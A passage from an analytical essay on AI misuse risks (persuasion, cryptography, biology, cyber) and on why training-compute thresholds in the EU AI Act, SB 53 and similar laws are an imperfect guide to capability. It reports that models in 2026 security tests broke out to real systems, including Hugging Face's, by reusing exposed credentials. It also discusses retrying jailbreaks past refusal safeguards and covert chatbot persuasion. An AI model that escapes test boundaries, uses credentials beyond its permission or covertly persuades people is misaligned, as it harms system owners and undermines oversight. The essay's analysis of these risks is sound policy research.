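Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a second team with several of the same members, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had weeks to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

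| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Producing text quickly doesn't require an unusually large model, which helps explain why compute matters so little here.

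The AI also changed what people did. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. As this example shows, persuasion is harmful only in some uses.

Among participants recontacted 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. Covert persuasion looks weaker still. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot secretly argued against participants' views on a universal basic income and shifted those views by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

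The number of attempts probably matters most in the formula. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to messages varies much more than the persuasiveness of each message, and that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. A campaign would gain far more from reaching ten times as many people than from using a model with ten times the training compute.

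### Cryptography: one success is enough

Anyone who finds a weakness in a widely used cipher can use it against everybody who relies on that cipher, whereas an intruder has to break into each network separately. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a discovery of this type. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for producing the digital signatures that computers use to check who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

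The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Cutting a nominal 128 bits to 64 would divide that work by about 18 billion billion.

A second discovery of the same weakness adds little, so the formula needs a different middle term. If each attempt has an independent chance p of finding a flaw, what matters is the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds:

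chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the flaw, 100 attempts have about a 10 per cent chance. Raising the chance per attempt to 1 per cent brings the total to 63 per cent, and raising it to 5 per cent brings it to more than 99 per cent. After that, further gains in ability barely change the chance of finding that flaw. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would look unreliable on a benchmark, but a buyer who could afford 100 attempts would almost certainly find the flaw. At HAWK's price, those attempts would cost $10 million, which is a lot for a criminal gang but not for a government.

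The attack on HAWK caused no damage because nobody had deployed HAWK. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. If the weakness had come to light ten years later, when banks and software companies might have been relying on HAWK, replacing it could have taken years. The harm from the same AI capability therefore depends on who finds the flaw and when. AI may make cryptography safer if designers can use it to look for flaws before anyone adopts a new method.

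### Biology: knowledge and laboratory skill

Attempts to use biological weapons are rare and unlikely to succeed, but the damage could be enormous. Even a modest increase in the chance of success would matter if many more people gained it. The main dispute is whether a model's advice gives a novice much practical ability.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. They then attempted tasks that together resembled a procedure for working with viruses. Four people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core procedure, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent).

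The models may still have helped with parts of the work. The group that had them did better on four of the five tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. When the tasks were pooled in a statistical model, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high for the group with AI models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished that it can't rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success.

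On-screen tests gave different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, as in Merali's tests of office work.

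The two results are consistent if laboratory work needs hands-on skills that are hard to learn from written advice. That bottleneck may not be permanent. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable. Better models could give clearer instructions or identify mistakes in a photograph, and some of the work could move to automated laboratories. A null result from 153 people using older models therefore can't serve as a lasting estimate of the risk.

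Biological risks can also be reduced before a model is trained. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering the training data of openly released protein models was an effective safeguard, though later fine-tuning might undo it.

### More flaws, but a steady share exploited

Greater hacking ability does not lead straight to damage, because attackers exploit only a small share of the software flaws that are discovered. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

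This is good evidence that most newly discovered flaws don't lead to attacks. An attacker needs only one way in, and many flaws are hard to exploit, affect few people or disappear with the next update. Researchers who find and report flaws are also helping defenders, so a larger total of known flaws partly measures how many can now be fixed.

But if the total grows, a steady share means more exploited flaws. If the share was 1.4 per cent in both years, attackers went from using fewer than 700 newly recorded flaws to using more than 1,400. If they had used the same number while researchers doubled the total, the share would have fallen to about 0.7 per cent. The steady share therefore suggests that exploitation grew along with discovery, although better detection of attacks could account for some of the growth.

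The share is a poor measure of harm for other reasons too. Attackers have had less time to use a flaw recorded in November than one recorded in January, so the figure for 2026 may still rise. The share also counts each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand, and leaves out attacks that need no new flaw. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems outside the tests, including Hugging Face's. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

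Direct evidence of attacks changed quickly that autumn. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of these attacks may have replaced ones that criminals would have made without AI, so the statement doesn't show how much total damage rose. Still, it makes it hard to argue from the steady share that nothing had changed.

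The NCSC also said that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Many attackers used inexpensive open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In the formula, the number of attempts had risen more than the skill behind each one, and attackers didn't need the model with the most training compute to make more attempts.

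A more useful set of measures would follow the formula and track the number of organisations that attackers broke into, the losses from each incident, and the time between the discovery of a flaw and most users installing a fix.

### Repair and the balance of attack and defence

The number of known but unrepaired flaws depends on how fast people find them and how long each one stays open. In a steady state:

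open flaws = flaws found per day × average days until repair

If researchers find 200 software flaws a day and each stays open for 30 days, 6,000 are open at any time. If the discovery rate doubles and repair time stays the same, the number rises to 12,000. Cutting repair time to 15 days brings it back to 6,000. Repair time has to include installation, because an update protects only those who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is.

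Software makers have sped up part of this process. Martin's November report on the NCSC's annual review quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that large providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. AI helps with both finding and fixing flaws. The slower steps are likely to be testing an update, scheduling it (a hospital can't restart all its machines whenever a patch appears) and replacing equipment that its maker no longer supports.

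Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that this gives attackers the advantage for now. Martin's September article reports Chismon's view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake on somebody else's network, but a defender whose agent shuts down the wrong server may stop the company's work. Defenders therefore have to keep more people involved, which creates the same bottleneck that limits AI's value in ordinary firms.

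That disadvantage applies mainly to changes on live systems. Defenders have an advantage before release because they can see their own source code, test it and fix a flaw that no attacker has found, as HAWK's designers could. Fogelson and colleagues point out that attack and defence need not improve along the same scale. One model might be slightly better at finding flaws and another at writing patches or spotting intruders, and the outcome depends on how the two interact. A general measure of capability can't show which side gains, and training compute is an even less direct indicator.

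Safeguards on the models themselves are another defence. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, a factor of nearly five. If the damage from each successful request rose by less than that factor, the formula would give lower expected harm for Astra, the more capable model.

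However, people who want forbidden help can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 59 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. It could also be higher, because a user can learn from each refusal.

Safeguards such as refusals and account checks work only while the developer controls access to the model. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a similar gap holds for later models, these safeguards give defenders less than a year to repair their systems before attackers can run a comparable model with no safeguards. AISI cautions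 that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview.

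## Why training compute has become a weaker guide to capability

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and models trained with more compute were fairly reliably more capable. Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, who gave those figures in 2025, thought the link between training compute and capability was weakening. Developers had found ways to raise capability that add little or nothing to the operations that count toward a legal threshold.

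### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and some models used much less compute than that. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

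Most of Anthropic's models from 2026 would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The admission is credible partly because it doesn't obviously serve Anthropic's interests. Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

The statement applies only to "most" models, and IT之家 reports no figure for any individual model. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later confirmed that the count includes post-training and reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. Those models were behind several of the year's biggest jumps in ability, so the threshold may have caught the most important Claude models even if it missed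 most of them.

It also covers only one company. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their figures. If he is right, a rival could need more than 10^26 FLOP to match a Claude model that used less, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the rival's model.

### Better algorithms and data

Better algorithms raise effective compute without adding to the training FLOP count. Researchers usually express the gain as a multiplier. If a method has a multiplier of four, a model trained with it on 10^25 FLOP performs as well as one trained without it on 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

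In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured such multipliers by removing improvements from a small language model one at a time. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Their effects overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The researchers also estimated from other studies that better data gives up to a threefold gain and sparse models about a twofold gain.

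Estimates of the overall pace of algorithmic progress are less consistent. Gundlach and colleagues cite an older study which found that algorithms became 2.83 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023, but their own reconstruction of the same period gives 2.1. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the exam scores and training compute of 809 models and found that shared progress multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, though nearly all of the gain came in the first half of that period. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies.

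If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a tenth after ln 10 / ln g years:

| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 3.1 years |
| Older study of the same period | 2.83 times | 2.2 years |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | about 3 times | 2.1 years |
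| Mertens and colleagues, 2023–2024 | about 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10 times | 1 year |

Threefold a year is probably the best current estimate, because it is recent and lies within the range of the other published figures. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 in about 2.1 years and to 10^24 in about 4.2.

The most efficient models improve faster than this average. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least training compute any major developer used to reach a modest score of 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. That minimum fell 50-fold from January 2023 to March 2025 at the latest, which is at least sixfold a year. When small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. A rule that aims to catch every model with a given dangerous ability has to allow for the most efficient developer rather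 than the average one.

Pre-training progress may also have sped up since these estimates. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's pre-training loss since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from 13 of the company's models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The data don't show how much of this came from extra compute and how much from better methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up, so that two years of research took effect at once. If so, the recent rate would be a poor guide to 2027.

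### Reasoning training

Gains from reasoning training, a form of post-training, don't show up in the loss as gains from better pre-training do. The developer gives a finished language model many problems with checkable answers and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever reasoning led to correct answers. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers.

An example from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model running at its high setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high scored 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, they scored 50 and 95 per cent. Reasoning training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Unlike the measured scores, that figure is an estimate, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1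 was built from GPT-4o.

Evidence published since then supports that guess. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss can't register anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, because that comes later. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with the company's version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these values from the article:

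| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which is consistent with shared pre-training, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either but still ranks below o1. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

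If Anthropic's index rises at the same rate as Epoch AI's, about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, o1's reasoning training raised capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate, also of about tenfold. The reasoning training would have added less than 10 per cent to a regulator's count of total operations.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a second example, though its training used more compute than in the first. According to Epoch AI, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Progress across the field also sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice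 as fast in April 2024, although the rough match in timing doesn't prove that reasoning training was the cause.

This gap in the count may partly close by itself. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If a developer uses a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal. After that, the growth has to slow, because reasoning compute can't grow faster than the developer's total budget for long. By then, half of the training compute would be reinforcement learning, and any law that counts post-training would include it.

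Companies usually keep these figures secret, so how far the shift has gone in 2026 is unclear. McCandlish's statement implies only that, for most of the year's Claude models, the two stages together used less than 10^26 FLOP. Even a complete count would combine operations that differ in their effect on capability. An operation spent on reasoning training has recently raised capability much more than one spent on further pre-training, though nobody has shown whether that advantage lasts as reasoning runs grow.

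### Computation in other models

A developer can also train one model with a lot of compute, then transfer some of its capability to another model trained with less. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone because they show which other tokens were plausible. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

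Three amounts of computation go into a distilled model. In a hypothetical example, a student with 20 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 500 billion parameters:

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher on the same tokens | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | assumed | 10^26 |

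Counting only the student's own training run would capture about 1 per cent of the total compute. Adding all of the teacher's training would overstate the student's share, since one teacher can train many students. Either way, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is a poor guide to what the student can do.

Distillation is common among leading developers. Meta distilled the mid-sized and small Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have used the larger Mythos 5 in a similar way to train Claude Opus 4.8. If so, the low training compute totals for some Claude models would leave out a larger run that those models relied on.

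Synthetic data works in a similar way, except that the student learns from text the other model has written, not from its probabilities. In an extreme case, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The European Commission counts this compute, but some work is harder to classify. Kimi K2's developers used models to build practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and grade ordinary data, and the compute used to reject bad pages improves the final model without training it.

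The compute used for reward models could also be large, but it goes into a separate model from the one they help train. During reinforcement learning, reward models score a model's attempts at tasks that a simple check can't grade, and better scoring lets the model learn more from each attempt. Training a reward model can require millions of sample answers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

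### Longer thinking and better tools

Capability can also increase after training if a user gives the model more inference compute, by letting it reason for longer or try several times. In their work on small developers, Gundlach and colleagues used a simple rule in which performance stays the same if training compute doubles and inference compute halves. Under that rule, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using ten times as much compute on each answer.

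For anyone who needs only a limited number of answers, longer thinking takes far less compute than training a larger model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters uses 4 × 10^15 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer. Ten times as much thinking adds 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP per answer. Training the larger model instead would add 9 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the extra thinking would use on 2.5 billion answers. A company serving the whole world might prefer the larger model, but a criminal with a few thousand questions would prefer the extra thinking.

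The rule has limits, because no amount of thinking will supply a fact the model never learned. It also works best where the model or its user can recognise a correct answer. But it undermines the assumption that a trained model has a fixed level of capability, since what the model can do depends partly on how much someone spends on using it.

Tools add capability with even less compute. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a Claude model to files, commands and other software, so the model can run a program, read the error message and try again. OpenAI's o3 scores much better with tools than without them. Better tools can improve a model that a regulator has already assessed, possibly long after its release, without changing its training compute.

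### Old capabilities spread while leaders reach new ones

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of efficiency gains. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and each developer, including those with the largest budgets, gets more capability from the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and a leading developer can use 10^27 FLOP on a training run while a small one can use 10^25. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the small developer reaches the capability in about 2.1 years. By then, the leader's 10^27 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^28 at the start. The leader is therefore likely to reach new capabilities first, even as old ones spread.

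Falling hardware prices strengthen the access effect. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the computers for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. After 2.1 years, reaching the same capability would take a tenth of the operations. If the amount of computing a dollar buys also grew 1.4-fold each year, each operation would cost about half as much. The total would fall to around $3.5 million, which many universities and wealthy individuals could afford.

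Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the leading models by less time than this example suggests. Fogelson and colleagues describe the delay as often less than a year. AISI's more recent finding, from 2026, is a delay of four to seven months, but it covers only cyber tasks.

Followers can keep the lag that short without a dramatic breakthrough. If leading developers use four times the compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient, their effective compute grows twelvefold. A model four to seven months behind then has roughly a quarter to just under half of the leader's effective compute. A leading model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore exceed a 10^26 threshold while an open model about half a year behind fell below it, even if both developers used equally good methods. With some distillation, the open model could be even further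 below the threshold.

A compute threshold protects against any particular danger only for a limited time. A dangerous ability will probably first appear in a model trained with a lot of compute, whose developer has to follow the rules. Months or years later, the same ability can appear in a model that falls below the threshold and is exempt. Defenders can still use the time in between to prepare.

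### How much compute still explains

Compute still matters, particularly at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attributed differences in MMLU-Pro scores to compute, shared progress over time, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation, while model-specific factors explained 47 per cent. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

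Llama 2 70B was the top model of the earliest period, and GPT-4.5 was the top model of the latest. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, and its score, corrected for guessing, was 84.6 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B. That is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so scaling alone would have produced a gain of 2.9, slightly more than the actual gain.

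That result depends on a very uncertain figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which Mertens and colleagues took from outside estimates. If the true figure were a tenth of that, scaling would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5. The larger limitation is that the study stops in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, so it can't measure the biggest recent gap in the count. Adding the ten reasoning models in the data made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

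The two percentages also describe different comparisons. Between the first and last frontier models, a 5,000-fold rise in compute outweighs any difference in methods. A threshold has to separate models that are much closer in compute, so differences in methods matter more. Even after allowing for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

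Assuming that this spread follows a bell curve, a rough calculation gives the chance that, of two models from the same developer and period, the one with more compute scores lower:

| Difference in compute | Chance that the larger run gives the lower score |
|---|---|
| 4 times | about 1 in 4 |
| 10 times | about 1 in 8 |
| 100 times | about 1 in 80 |

On the hardest MATH problems, the spread in efficiency was 186-fold, which raises the chance for a tenfold difference to about one in five. Dangerous abilities are also specialised, so the mathematics figures may be the better guide to them. Compute reliably distinguishes a leading model from a hobbyist's, but it is much less reliable for distinguishing a model just above a threshold from one just below it.

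The same data don't support McCandlish's belief that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. The estimates put OpenAI slightly ahead, but they are far too imprecise to rank the two companies, and Anthropic may have pulled ahead since March 2025.

### Whether better methods need large runs

The strongest argument for continuing to watch compute is that some improvements in algorithms work only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, the leading design before it, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Its advantage kept growing because its loss fell faster as compute rose.

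For a typical large training run in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the switch to transformers increased efficiency by an extrapolated factor of 352. Balancing model size against the amount of training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, added a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might have increased efficiency only about 20-fold. If most algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way, small developers benefit much less from new algorithms than large ones, and limiting compute would also slow the progress that reduces the need for compute.

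The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 rests on a very long extrapolation. They also cover methods only up to 2023 and leave out reasoning training and distillation. Their results may be compatible with Mertens and colleagues' finding that the greatest savings came in small models that reached a modest score, though the two seem to conflict. The "small" models in that study used around 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP, at least 100,000 times as much as 10^16. They may also have learned from larger models, which would give them the benefit of scale without a large training run of their own. Mertens and colleagues list such teacher models among the possible reasons why developers differ in efficiency.

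Davidson concludes that growth in training scale only slightly inflates estimates of algorithmic progress from one year to the next, but can greatly inflate comparisons between today's methods and those of a decade ago. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the older methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of a little over three. Tested at the 2025 scale, they might reduce it by a factor of only 2.5.

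The spread of dangerous abilities depends on the gain at the smaller size, because that gain determines what a developer below the threshold can do. If it is 2.5-fold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would take about 2.5 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, instead of 2.1. Scale dependence of that size would delay the spread by about five months. Only a much stronger dependence, like that seen in the switch from LSTMs to transformers, would keep a capability out of small developers' reach for long, and they could still obtain it through distillation.

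## Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers chose their compute thresholds before most of the evidence on efficiency and reasoning training existed. President Biden set the first one in the United States in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, developers had to notify the government of such models, report how they secured the weights (the trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

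President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Congress has passed nothing to replace it, but three states and South Korea have since adopted the same figure of 10^26.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can add models below the threshold | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
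| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Advanced technology and serious potential effects on people | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California, plus independent audits | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Europe: a presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in that group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise.

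A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. As Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

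Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case, based on their capabilities. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. A small model distilled from a much larger one could therefore still be subject to the full set of duties, but only if somebody first noticed how capable it was.

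Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a change.

The Commission's guidelines add two compute figures. A model that can generate text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most businesses that adapt a large model don't take on these duties.

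### California and the laws modelled on it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is a fixed definition rather than a rebuttable presumption, so no other model qualifies, whatever its capabilities. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies.

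The bill then divides developers by revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report with each release, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large" developer, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that had raised billions but sold almost nothing would have only the duties that apply to every developer.

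Legislators narrowed the bill before it became law. According to a California Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust the definitions. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

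Its instructions for that review favour a measure like compute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would do badly on the first two criteria, even if it tracked risk well.

Maldonado reports that New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from larger ones and also required a model to have cost at least $100 million in computing. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Removing the cost test widened the law slightly, but the law no longer directly addresses distillation, one of the main ways to gain capability without a large training run.

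Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law otherwise closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and its framework and audit requirements begin in 2028.

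South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which is easier to change than a statute. The decree covers systems that meet a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and can affect people's lives, safety or basic rights on a large scale. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks and prepare for incidents. When the law took effect, the science ministry knew of no system that met all three conditions.

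The laws also count compute differently. SB 53 covers both integer and floating-point operations, while the European threshold mentions only floating-point operations. This makes little difference now but would matter if developers switched to training with integers. The treatment of synthetic data already matters, because the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, while the Californian definition mentions only training and modifications of the model. In the earlier example of distillation, training the student took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and running the teacher took 10^25. If the Commission counted both, the student would be just above the European threshold. The student's training compute alone is about an eighth of that threshold.

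### The case for a first filter

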